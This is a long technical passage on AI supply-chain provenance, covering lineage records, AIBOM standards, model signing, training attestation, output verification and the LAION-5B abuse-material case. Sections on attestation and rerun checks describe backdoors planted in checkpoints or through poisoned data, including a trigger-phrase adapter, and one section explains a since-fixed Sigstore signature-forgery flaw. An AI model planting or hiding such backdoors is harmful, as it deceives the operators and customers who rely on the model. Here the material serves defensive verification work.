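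The labels on natural failures are also open to dispute. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent fails to catch it, Chen and colleagues blame the second if its job was to check. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations. It also finds that models perform well when they can give several answers and the benchmark accepts more than one, so some answers counted as errors in the table may be reasonable alternatives.

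A more serious problem is that the cause may not be an agent at all, a point made in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Wang and colleagues searched the 58 runs of the hand-built system in the Who&When benchmark for provider errors. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The label for each run still had to be an agent, and in most of these runs it was not the one the filter had stopped. Some of the runs may already have been failing, but the benchmark had no label for the filter.

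The insurer has the same difficulty. Even if a perfect step-level method showed that the search step had returned the wrong passage, the staff would still have to find out whether the embedding model, the index or the documents had changed. A single trace contains no old version for comparison. If the trace records version hashes, the staff can look up when each part last changed and restore its earlier version in a replay.

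The method of Yuan and colleagues comes closer to identifying a version. It uses a list of versioned items, such as prompts, policy texts and procedures, each with a staff-approved replacement. During training, it replays tasks with various combinations of replacements and learns to predict the replacements' Shapley-style effects. It can then recommend a replacement for a new failure without replaying the task.

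On 114 simulated support tasks, 83 of which failed at first, the method's first choice of item was right 80.7% of the time. Applying its recommendations repaired 52 of the failures and broke one of the 31 tasks that had succeeded. But the method predicts which replacement will help, not which recent change caused the failure. For example, a new prompt might compensate for a bad index. The method also can't recommend a replacement that isn't on its list, so it can't address most faults inside a hosted model.

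The insurer can use replay to show that a new release of the base checkpoint caused the decline, by restoring the old release. But it can only restore a checkpoint as a whole, so to learn whether the fault came from new training data or from another model merged into the weights, it would need to know what the developer had used to make each release.

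## Listing a model's data, parent models and other inputs

Only the developer's records can show what went into each release of the insurer's base checkpoint. Cesarano and Monperrus describe such records as a lineage graph, in which the nodes are artifacts and the edges are the transformations that make new artifacts from existing ones, such as fine-tuning a model on a dataset.

### What a complete record holds

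For each dataset, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends recording an identifier, a hash of the version, the preprocessing, the sampling method and the period for which the data is valid. The record should also include the original sources, their state on the day of collection and the settings of the collection software. Even a change in how often the software retries a failed download can alter the dataset. If people labelled the data, the labels depend on their instructions, who they were and how the project settled disagreements.

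Earlier models can contribute in several ways. In fine-tuning, the new model starts from a parent's weights. In distillation, it learns to imitate the output of a teacher model, so it can pick up the teacher's errors without inheriting any of its weights. In merging, a developer combines the weights of two or more parents, in the simplest case by averaging them:

*w* = *α* *w*_A + (1 − *α*) *w*_B

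If a weight is 0.5 in parent A and 0.1 in parent B, and *α* is 0.6, the merged weight is 0.34. The record therefore needs the proportions as well as the parents' hashes.

The record should also cover the training code and settings, including the code's commit, the package lockfile, the random seeds and hyperparameters such as the number of training steps.

A developer usually saves many checkpoints during training and releases only one. Suppose the developer rejects every checkpoint that scores below 85% on a safety test, then picks the remaining one that scores highest on customer-service questions. Both tests affect which checkpoint is released, even though the model never trained on them. If the customer-service test contains wrong answers, the developer may have chosen the wrong checkpoint. An auditor can investigate this only if the record includes the test versions, the scores and the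 85% threshold.

The last entries cover conversions after training, such as quantization. Some quantization methods round the weights based on a small sample of text, so this step can also have a dataset as an input.

### The assistant's lineage graph

Suppose the developer of the insurer's base checkpoint publishes a complete record. Combined with the insurer's own records, it gives this graph:

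| Artifact | Inputs | Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model F | Filtered web text | Training from scratch |
| Chat model C | F and support conversations | Fine-tuning |
| Document model D | F and answers written by teacher model T | Distillation |
| Base checkpoint 91ab | C (60%) and D (40%) | Merging |
| Adapter 2f70 | 91ab and customer letters d5c8 | LoRA training |
| Index 77c4 | Policy documents and embedding model a3d9 | Encoding the passages |

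The base checkpoint has two parents, C and D, which both descend from F, so a fault in F can reach the assistant through either one. If T's developer announces that T often invented rules about flood cover, the insurer can follow the graph from T to its answers, then to D, the base checkpoint and the adapter. A record that listed only C as the parent would not show this path from T.

The graph can also help the staff find out why a new release of the base checkpoint made the assistant worse. If the only change in the release's entries is a newer version of D, that version is a likely cause. To confirm this, the developer could merge C with the old D and test the result.

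Operators can create further links without noticing. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that many operators send logs and user feedback from a running system back into training. If the insurer trains its next adapter on the assistant's best replies, everything that produced those replies becomes an ancestor of the new adapter.

### Where developers keep these records

Much of this information is first recorded in an experiment tracker, such as MLflow, which stores the settings and results of each training run. A model registry keeps numbered versions of the finished models and can link each one to its run. These tools store only what the training script sends them, so the script has to log each dataset's hash as well as its name.

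*AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that most mainstream training platforms put ease of use ahead of auditability. Developers do the same under pressure. For *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten practitioners, most of whom had worked on AI software, in 2022 and 2023. The main theme was inadequate traceability. An engineer at a startup said the company usually gave documentation a low priority, so the engineer later spent a lot of time explaining things to colleagues.

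Trackers are usually private, so outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. On Hugging Face, this is mainly the model card, a page describing the model's purpose, training and limitations. Its structured header has a `base_model` field for one or more parents, and can indicate whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. The uploader fills in the `base_model` field and can leave it blank. The field gives the parent's address on the hub but not its commit, so it doesn't identify which version of the parent was used.

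### How CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) records such information in a machine-readable form. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components. The two dominant formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX added fields for models and data in June 2023 (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026, *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*), and SPDX did so in April 2024. The SPDX working group considered 103 possible fields and adopted 36, giving priority to information that real projects were likely to have.

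| | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component with a built-in model card | An AI package with fields for hyperparameters, metrics, limitations and energy use |
| Dataset | A data component with a location and a classification, such as "public" | A dataset package with fields for origin, collection, preprocessing and known biases |
| Training data | A reference in the model card | A `trainedOn` relationship |
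| Test data | The same list of datasets | A `testedOn` relationship |
| Parent models | A list of ancestors under `pedigree` | `ancestorOf` and `descendantOf` relationships |

Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424*, the formal version of CycloneDX, uses "pedigree" for data about a component's lineage or the process behind it. An entry for the insurer's base checkpoint, modelled on the example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, could look like this, with the hash again cut to four digits:

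```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "base",
  "version": "4c1e",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "91ab"}],
  "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
    {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "chat-model-C", "version": "2.1"},
    {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "document-model-D", "version": "1.4"}
  ]},
  "modelCard": {"modelParameters": {"datasets": [
    {"ref": "support-conversations"},
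    {"ref": "teacher-answers"}
  ]}}
}
```

The entry names both parents, but it has no standard fields for the merge, its 60:40 proportions, the teacher's role or the 85% threshold. If the developer listed the teacher, T, as an ancestor, readers might think the model had inherited T's weights, but leaving T out would hide its influence. The developer could put these facts in free text or link to a separate description of the production process, but a program that compares thousands of AIBOMs would have no standard place to read them from.

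SPDX has similar gaps. Its `RelationshipType` list has no type for a teacher, a merge or a quantization, though `hasVariant` could link a checkpoint to its quantized copy. The field `metricDecisionThreshold` is meant for the cut-off used to calculate a metric, such as the probability above which a classifier counts a letter as urgent, so it doesn't suit the 85% rule despite its name.

A valid AIBOM can also leave out most of a model's origins. The conformance rules for SPDX's *AI* profile require each model to have a declared licence and a concluded licence, which is the one the AIBOM's author decides applies. They do not require the AIBOM to list any training data or parent models. A minimal example from the SPDX AI Working Group gives a sentiment classifier's test score and energy use but not its data or parent models.

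The next version, SPDX 3.1, may close some of these gaps. SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate for testing in January and warned that features could still change. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, reports that the new version raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 and updates the AI and dataset profiles. The working group had postponed fields for configuration and deployment to this version because they were hard to capture.

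### How complete AIBOMs are

Filling in an AIBOM by hand is slow, so several tools generate one from existing records. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that copies settings and results from MLflow and uses a language model to write descriptions from the code and documentation. The researchers tested it on eight open-source projects and rated 59% of the 124 generated fields perfect and 32% good, which leaves about 11 fields with serious omissions or errors. Fields copied from structured records were consistently perfect. The language model sometimes invented facts, and the material it read often didn't mention the limitations of the model being described. The researchers had added MLflow to the projects themselves, so the test shows how well the tool works when good records exist but doesn't measure how often companies have them.

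Records of third-party models are harder to fill in. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe a multinational software company where automated collection could fill only 40% of the fields in these records.

The largest measurement comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They started with 2.9 million public models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on each. The generator scores its own output out of 100. For each category of fields, it calculates

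category score = (fields filled / fields in the category) × weight

and adds up the results. It then applies a penalty if too many important fields are missing.

| Category | Weight | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External links | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

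The points add up to about 57, and a 5% penalty would reduce that to 54.2, close to the reported mean of 54.31. No model scored above 68.7. The required fields describe the AIBOM file itself, such as its format and serial number. The generator fills them in, so every model gets 20 points even if the file contains no information about the model.

For tracing origins, the individual fields are more useful than the total score. The AIBOMs listed a licence for 71,640 models (73%) and at least one dataset for 38,542 (39%). They listed a dataset for 65% of models with a linked research paper and 35% of the rest. The fields reported in the study do not include a parent model. This omission is serious because many of the 269 top-scoring models were quantized or redistributed copies of well-known models, for which the parent is the most important fact.

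Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. None of the 97,940 AIBOMs had an entry for intended use or evaluation metrics, although many model cards on Hugging Face discuss both. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. The study therefore measures how much this generator could find, which is less than developers have published.

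The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, not whether its contents are true. Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 went beyond placeholder text. If the insurer listed "customer letters" as its adapter's dataset, the field would get full credit even if the adapter had been trained on different letters.

### What the law requires in late 2026

No major law requires an AIBOM by name, but several require some of the information that one would hold:

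| Rule | Who must act | What they provide, and to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's developer | Technical documentation to regulators on request, information to companies building on the model, and a public summary of the training content | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for older models) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Technical documentation to regulators on request | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
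| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | An SBOM to regulators on request | December 11, 2027 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | A public summary of the training data | January 1, 2026 |
| G7 guidance | Nobody | 48 suggested AIBOM fields | Voluntary |

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's dates for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

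The insurer's base checkpoint is probably a general-purpose model under the Act. If its developer released it under a free and open-source licence, the developer may be exempt from providing the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer must still publish the summary of training content. The European Commission's template for that summary covers the main datasets, the most heavily used websites, and any general-purpose models that the developer modified or used to generate training data, so the summary should reveal some parents and teachers. The template doesn't cover dataset hashes or merge proportions.

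The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems. Their documentation must cover the training data and its origins, the design and testing of the system, and any pre-trained models from other companies. The systems must also record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The insurer's policy assistant probably doesn't count as high-risk, but a system that set prices for individual health insurance would. The insurer could use its traces as the required logs, although the Act doesn't require each entry to include version hashes.

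Rajbahadur and colleagues found that SPDX has fields for 13 of the 14 kinds of information that the Act requires providers to enter in the EU's register of high-risk systems. They found no field for the parties involved in testing. The register requires much less information than the full technical documentation, so this result doesn't show that an AIBOM could replace that documentation.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM that covers at least a product's direct dependencies, but it doesn't mention datasets or parent models. California's law requires developers to publish a summary of the training data, including its sources, its size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how they cleaned it. The law may apply to the insurer, because it defines "developer" to include a company that substantially modifies a system by fine-tuning it. If the insurer offers the assistant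 to customers in California, it may have to publish a summary of the letters used to train its adapter.

Official guidance on AIBOMs is broader but weaker. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended in 2023 that SBOMs include AI models and their data. The G7's cybersecurity agencies published their list of 48 "minimum elements" in 2026. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the list can't serve as a minimum because its elements are explicitly not mandatory. It adds that some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently.

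### Why developers withhold origins, and the case for disclosure

Friedman and Leiserson report that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets. Finding a good mixture of data takes many expensive experiments, and a detailed list would let competitors copy the mixture.

Licences and liability also give developers reasons not to list inputs. A dataset's licence may allow only research use, and a hosted model's terms may forbid customers from using its output to train a competing model. A developer that broke these terms would be publishing evidence of it by listing the dataset or model. Naming a collection of books or personal records could also lead to a lawsuit. A developer that gives an honest, detailed list may therefore face more claims than one that writes only "publicly available data", unless the law requires the same detail from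 both.

Some developers lack information about their model's inputs. For example, a company that bought a dataset may not know how the seller filtered it. Friedman and Leiserson want developers to record such gaps as "known unknowns", so that readers can tell whether the developer lacked the information or forgot to address the question. The SPDX technical team's task list includes adding "known unknown" and "redacted" properties.

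Disclosure is most useful after something goes wrong. Just as saved lockfiles could show who had installed the compromised LiteLLM releases, complete records would let a company find every model it uses that was trained on a poisoned public dataset. Without them, it has to ask every supplier and wait. Friedman and Leiserson also argue that buyers who can see where components came from can favour suppliers with better ones, which rewards careful developers.

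The memo proposes working on the supply of this information and the demand for it together. To improve supply, developers, customers and governments would agree on a short list of required fields, starting with names, versions, hashes, licences, suppliers and known lineage. To create demand, contracts would require suppliers to keep an internal inventory of their models, datasets and software and to answer questions about it. The payment card industry already requires a similar inventory for software. Without demand, talks over the list could last for years, and without an agreed list, every customer might ask for something different. The memo's model legislation allows 540 days to settle the list and another 180 to put it into government purchasing rules, about two years in total.

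An internal inventory also protects trade secrets better than publication does. A European company worried about privacy could ask the supplier to confirm that all the training data came from places with data protection laws, without seeing the data or a list of its sources. But the customer has to trust the supplier's answer. Friedman and Leiserson would rely on contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification to keep suppliers honest.

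Purchasing rules would give the insurer more influence over its hosted provider than over the developer of its base checkpoint. The insurer pays the provider, so it can require an inventory before renewing the contract. It downloaded the base checkpoint for free, so it has no contract to enforce and depends on the developer's model card and public summary.

A developer can also commit to a dataset without revealing it, by publishing the dataset's hash in the AIBOM. In a dispute, the developer could show the data to an auditor, who would recompute the hash. A match would prove that these were the files the developer had listed, but not that it had used them to train the model.

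## Proving that a record of origin is true

Signatures, attestations and mathematical proofs can replace some of the insurer's trust in a developer's records with evidence. The evidence the insurer needs depends on the claim it wants to check:

| Claim | Evidence | Whom the insurer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| This file is unchanged since the developer signed it | A signature over the file's hash | The developer, and the service that vouches for its key |
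| This process made this file from these inputs | A record signed by the system that ran the process | The operator of that system, or the maker of its chips |
| This model produced this answer | A fingerprint, hardware record or mathematical proof for each reply | An auditor or a chip maker, or with a mathematical proof, almost nobody |

### Signing a model

The hash in a lockfile can't show whether the staff pinned the right file, so Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, also recommends signatures. A signature lets the staff check who published the file before they pin it.

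The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for model signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works with several kinds of key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore, an open-source signing service that spares developers from guarding a long-lived key. With Sigstore, signing and checking work as follows:

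1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys. The developer logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to the developer's identity for about ten minutes.
3. The program signs the manifest with the private key and then discards that key.
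4. It enters the signature and certificate in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed.
5. The developer publishes the signature as a separate file beside the model, with proof of the log entry.
6. The insurer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. It also checks that the certificate names the right developer and was valid at the time of signing.

The insurer has to state whose signature it expects, because a stranger can also make a valid signature. The log is public, so the developer can also use it to find any entry where a rogue employee signed a model in the company's name.

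A flaw in Sigstore shows how much depends on the checking software. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on December 3, 2026, describes how an attacker with one stolen login token could have signed files indefinitely. In Ed25519, a common signature method, a signature consists of a point *R* on a curve and a number *s*. The checker accepts it if

*s*·*B* = *R* + *h*·*A*

where *B* is a fixed point, *A* is the public key and *h* is a hash that depends on the message. Sigstore accepted a public key equal to the curve's version of zero. With that key, *h*·*A* is zero for every message, so an attacker can pick any *s*, set *R* = *s*·*B* and use the same signature on every file. A timestamp from the certificate's ten valid minutes covers the signature rather than the file, so the attacker could reuse that too. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released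 fixes the same day.

The signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Some large publishers now use it. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* states that the company signs every model in its NGC catalogue, and its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes the same format for agent skills. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is also adopting it.

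NVIDIA tells customers to download the certificate for checking signatures from its own catalogue service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so a customer should keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier download.

A signature also stops applying once anyone changes the files. If the insurer makes a 4-bit copy of a signed checkpoint, the developer's signature will not match it, so the insurer has to sign the copy.

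### Recording how a file was made

OMS has an optional section for extra facts, and Maruseac and colleagues hope to add training data sources and hardware details to it. For now, a signature shows who released a model but not how they made it. Showing how it was made requires an attestation from the system that made it. The open-source framework in-toto defines the attestation's outer format, a statement that ties the hashes of one or more files to claims about them. SLSA's build provenance is a standard set of such claims. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains that one part of the provenance describes the build and its inputs, and another describes the particular run.

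The developer of the insurer's base checkpoint made it by merging chat model C and document model D. A simplified SLSA record of the merge, with short hashes, could look like this:

```yaml
subject: {name: base checkpoint, sha256: 91ab}
buildDefinition:
  buildType: weighted-merge
  externalParameters: {C: 0.6, D: 0.4}
  resolvedDependencies:
    - {name: chat-model-C, sha256: 52e0}
    - {name: document-model-D, sha256: b7f3}
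runDetails:
  builder: merge-server
```

The person requesting the build chooses the external parameters, so SLSA treats them as untrusted and requires recipients to check them. If someone had swapped the 0.6 and the 0.4, the record would still be genuine, but it would describe a different model.

The in-toto and SLSA specifications do not support Cesarano and Monperrus's claim that the two frameworks model only deterministic steps with a single parent. SLSA's list of dependencies can have any number of entries and is meant to cover everything the build fetches. SLSA also doesn't require a build to give the same result twice. It lets the build system include extra parameters "to enable reproducible builds", which makes sense only if some builds are not reproducible.

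The two researchers are right, however, that the formats don't yet describe AI lineage well. SLSA has no shared build type for a merge, so it has no standard way to record one, and neither do AIBOMs.

Documenting distillation takes two records, one for generating answers with teacher model T and one for training student model D on those answers. A program can link the records because both contain the same hash of the answers file. But no standard field identifies T as a teacher, and if T is a hosted model, the record can contain only its name.

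Release decisions are harder to record in full. In a SLSA verification summary, a named verifier records that an artifact met a policy. The developer could use one to record that the released checkpoint passed its 85% safety threshold, but the summary would not list the rejected checkpoints or their scores, which an auditor would need to check the developer's choice.

A record can also omit a parent model. SLSA requires only a "best effort" list of dependencies, even at Build Level 3, a high level of assurance. A missing compiler version rarely matters to a customer, but if the record omits a parent model, the customer may be unable to trace a fault to its source.

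In SLSA's working draft *Dependency provenance*, a company's record of bringing in an outside package can point to the supplier's own verified record. A similar link would let the insurer's record for its adapter refer to the developer's record for the base checkpoint.

### Signing records during training

In *AIBoMGen*, the training platform writes the record, so the developer can't alter it. Developers upload a dataset, a starting model and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and hashes the inputs and outputs. It then signs an in-toto record and an AIBOM that refers to that record. Developers can't run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record.

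This restriction is the main drawback. The prototype supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow, a machine learning framework, and would need new approved procedures before it could train the insurer's adapter. On one consumer GPU, producing the record took only about 0.4 seconds, or 3% of a 13-second training run and 0.2% of a 231-second one. The longer runs made more passes over the data, which added nothing to hash, so these timings don't show how the added time grows with dataset and model size. The paper does not report how many parameters the tested models had.

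The platform's record is only as trustworthy as its operator, which holds the signing key. The record also doesn't show whether the data was good. If a developer uploads a valid dataset that contains poisoned examples, the platform will still record its hash accurately.

### When a valid signature covers a bad model

An attacker may also take over the system that signs the records. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an attacker who compromises a legitimate training cluster and plants a backdoor (a hidden response to some trigger) in the checkpoint. The cluster then signs a valid record for the backdoored file. They argue that in-toto and SLSA "relocate" the problem, because the recipient now has to trust the signer.

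*Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, the maker of a popular computer vision package. The first malicious releases came from the project's official release process and carried valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those files had no attestations. Investigators used this difference to separate the two groups. Attestations did not stop the first releases, but they showed which part of the project to investigate.

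If a build is reproducible, an outsider can detect such tampering by rebuilding the file and comparing hashes. But training rarely produces the same weights twice, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a model was tampered with. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that nobody can verify a trained model this way. LMSYS's matching runs suggest that this conclusion is too strong, though outsiders can rarely repeat a training run exactly. Cesarano and Monperrus also discuss several alternatives.

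### Hashing the steps that repeat exactly

They consider it most practical to split the production process into steps and check every deterministic one by hash. Anyone who has C and D can calculate 0.6 × C + 0.4 × D with the same software and compare the result's hash with 91ab. Merging is therefore easy to verify, although it is awkward to describe in a standard record. An auditor can also repeat quantization, file conversion and most data cleaning if the record includes the code, settings and any random seeds.

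In the insurer's lineage graph, the training of foundation model F, the fine-tuning of C, the distillation of D and the training of the adapter still need other evidence. Splitting the process identifies these steps but does not supply that evidence. If an attacker put a backdoor into C, for example, the merge would still pass its check, because it would combine C and D correctly.

### Attesting training in secure hardware

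A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. Before training starts, the processor hashes the program it has loaded there. The program then trains the model and hashes the data and the finished checkpoint. The processor signs all these hashes with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of an approved training program.

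Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built such a system, *Atlas*, at Intel. When a training step uses an input that has its own record, Atlas puts that record's hash into the new record. The record for the base checkpoint would contain the hash of C's record, which would contain the hash of F's. If someone later rewrote F's record, its hash would no longer match the one in C's record. Atlas also stores the records in a public log.

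*Laminator* (Duddu, Gunn and Asokan, 2024) describes a system that can sign other facts, such as a model's accuracy on a particular test set. An auditor can combine these records to confirm that the model with a given score was trained on a given dataset.

| System | What vouches for the record | Models tested | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The platform's key | Small TensorFlow models | About 0.4 seconds a run |
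| Atlas | Intel TDX hardware | BERT, an older language model, and search-ranking models based on two 2-billion-parameter models | Under 8%, in preliminary tests |
| Laminator | Intel SGX hardware | 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters | At most 0.32% |

The 0.32% leaves out any slowdown from the secure hardware itself, because Duddu and colleagues measured only the time that hashing and signing added to a program already running on it. They also trained on a server's main processor, and the long training times make the percentage smaller. One text model with about 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train, and signing its record added an eighth of a second.

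Large models need GPUs, and Spoczynski and colleagues list GPU attestation as a remaining gap in their system. Newer GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have secure modes, but Cesarano and Monperrus judged in April 2026 that hardware-backed attestation did not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

Secure hardware would stop some attacks on a training cluster, such as changes to the training program, because the program's hash would no longer match the approved one. But if an intruder poisoned the data before training, the record would be correct and the model would still have a backdoor. The auditor also has to trust the chip maker. Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from Intel's secure environments, and an attacker who obtained a chip's signing key could forge its records.

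### Comparing reruns within a tolerance

An auditor without special hardware can repeat the training and check whether the disputed model falls within the normal range of results. Suppose ten clean reruns of the insurer's adapter score 84% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The auditor might accept any adapter that scores within two standard deviations of that average, or between 82.8% and 85.2%.

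This test can detect a skipped training stage or a much smaller dataset, but it's weak against a deliberate backdoor. An adapter trained to output a promise of a payout only when a question contains a secret phrase would get a normal score. Cesarano and Monperrus cite work by Gu and colleagues in which maliciously trained models passed standard validation but produced the outputs an attacker wanted on inputs the attacker had chosen.

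Checking short stretches of training allows a tighter tolerance, because small differences have less time to grow. The developer saves 1,000 checkpoints during training, and the auditor picks 50 stretches at random, reruns each from its saved starting point and compares the weights at the end. This takes about 5% of the original training compute. If an attacker interfered with 10 of the 1,000 stretches, the auditor has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of picking at least one of them. The saved checkpoints could also be forgeries. Duddu and colleagues warn that others have found Jia and colleagues' early scheme for proving training easy to evade.

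### Proving which model answered

Even a perfect record of how a model was made doesn't show that a provider used that model to label a complaint. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif states that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data. The insurer can run statistical tests on a hosted model without the provider's permission, but it needs the provider's help to get stronger evidence.

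With TOPLOC, a method from January 2025, the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each reply. The fingerprint encodes the largest numbers in the model's final layer. An auditor with the same weights runs the finished reply through the model and compares the numbers, allowing for small rounding differences. This check is faster than generating the reply because the auditor can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one. A fingerprint for 32 tokens takes a few hundred bytes, while saving all the numbers would take 262 KB in a model with 4,096 two-byte numbers per token.

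A dishonest provider could write the reply with a cheaper model and then run the text through the advertised one to get a correct fingerprint. This would reduce the saving but might still be worthwhile. To catch this, the auditor would also have to check whether the advertised model was likely to choose those words, as API-TAIL does. For a closed model, the insurer would need somebody with access to the weights to do both checks.

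Secure hardware avoids that difficulty because the processor can sign the hash of a model without revealing its weights. In Duddu and colleagues' tests, attesting a single answer added 39% to 3,955% to the time needed to produce it. These percentages are high mainly because the models were tiny and some answered in under a millisecond. The hardware signature took 23 to 32 milliseconds, which would add about 2% to the 1,360 milliseconds that the insurer's assistant takes to write its reply about the burst pipe.

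Hashing the weights for every reply would be too slow. At the speed measured for the largest model, about 0.6 GB a second, a 16 GB checkpoint would take 26 seconds. The provider should hash the weights once, when loading them, and have the hardware attest a new signing key. It can then sign each reply with that key. Signing took less than 5 milliseconds in the tests.

The provider has to buy suitable hardware and let somebody inspect the serving program, whose hash changes with every update. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware promising but note that it depends on the provider's infrastructure. A related proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE, would make a model's weights usable only on approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the proposal's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead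 of evidence from real chips.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the weights. With each reply, it supplies a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced that output from the customer's input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the model is closed, the proof can show that the weights haven't changed since the insurer tested them, but not that they are the ones the provider advertised. The insurer could pin the complaint sorter's weights by putting the commitment in its lockfile.

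The obstacle is the amount of computing the proofs require, which Cai and colleagues describe as substantial for large language models. Proofs of training require even more. Duddu and colleagues cite a system that took 72 seconds to run and prove one training pass over 262,144 records for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with only about a thousand weights.

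## Finding a model's ancestors and descendants when records are missing

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned web images. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on parts of it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes comparing hashes of the images with those of known abuse images and using other methods to find new candidates, which outside organisations then checked. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of them confirmed.

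Cesarano and Monperrus write that Stanford advised developers to withdraw models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, but that nobody could automate this because no software linked the dataset to the models made from it. Coverage in Forbes suggests the advice covered only models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Even following this narrower advice required a list of every model derived from that checkpoint, and no such list existed.

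### What happened after the LAION-5B report

LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the dataset, took it down immediately and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports checking the dataset against about 16 million hashes from child protection organisations, along with others from Thiel, and removing 2,236 links, including the 1,008. It believes most of the other removed links were already dead. LAION could run this check without opening any images because it had already computed a hash for each one in early 2023, to stop anyone from swapping the images behind the links.

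People who built their own datasets from LAION-5B can clean them by deleting every entry that is missing from the new version. The new version also leaves out tens of millions of legal images, so comparing the old and new versions doesn't reveal which links were illegal.

Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the new release but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". One of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after the report. The company Runway removed it the day before LAION's announcement and called this a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained.

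Copies of the model remained, including an archived one that ZXC172 offers on the same site in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. But some legitimate software stopped working. Nair explained in a post on Hugging Face that one common way of loading related models looked up their settings in Runway's repository. That method now failed unless the user had a saved copy or pointed the program to another address.

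Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes the checkpoint as a continuation of version 1.2, fine-tuned on a selection of LAION images. A reader of that card could have connected the model to the LAION dataset within minutes. Listing the models derived from it was much harder, because a program could not have relied on finding such sentences across a whole hub. Missing lineage was also only part of the problem, since even with a complete list, only the people hosting each copy could take it down. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes the same difficulty with open datasets that have no central host.

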